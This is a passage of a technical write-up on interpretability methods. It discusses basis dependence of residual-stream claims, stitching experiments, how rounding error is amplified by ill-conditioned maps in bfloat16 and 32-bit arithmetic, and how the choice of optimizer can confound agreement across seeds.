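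Testing too small a class of transformations causes the opposite error, because a claim about one coordinate of a residual stream can hold under every permutation and still fail under a rotation. In stitching, a small class can make networks look more different than they are. When Godfrey and colleagues stitched vision transformers together after each block, stitching layers limited to permutation and scaling lost a lot of accuracy. They expected this because those blocks don't end in an activation function, so nothing in the architecture makes the networks' individual axes match.

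Undoing a map with condition number κ can multiply the relative rounding error by up to κ. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes a number by at most about 0.000006 percent, so κ = 100 does little harm. But rounding in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can change a number by up to 0.4 percent, and κ = 100 could turn that into an error of 40 percent.

Rounding can also make the analysis itself less accurate. If the activations start with identity covariance, a map with κ = 1,000 gives them a covariance matrix with a condition number of one million. Inverting that matrix in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, may leave only one reliable digit. CCA results can then change after a rewriting, even though CCA is exactly invariant in theory. Repeating the test in 64-bit arithmetic distinguishes rounding error, which nearly disappears, from a real dependence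 on the coordinates, which remains.

Agreement between seeds can be misleading because changing the seed usually changes only the starting weights and the order of the data. The optimizer, learning rate and architecture stay the same. Adam, for instance, can give every run a few outlier coordinates, which the kurtosis test detects, but these outliers could vanish with another optimizer.

The same concern applies to stitching. Godfrey and colleagues trained all their convolutional networks with Adam and the same settings. Adam's dependence on the coordinate axes may have helped align features with individual channels in every network, and ReLU alone might produce less agreement. Repeating the experiment with SGD or Muon, which commute with rotations, would separate Adam's influence from ReLU's.

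Retraining a large language model several times usually costs too much. Researchers can instead test smaller models, some trained with the same recipe and others with a different optimizer, but agreement among them is only indirect evidence about the large model. Without that evidence, researchers should report a finding that changes under rewriting as a fact about one checkpoint and state the coordinates in which it holds.
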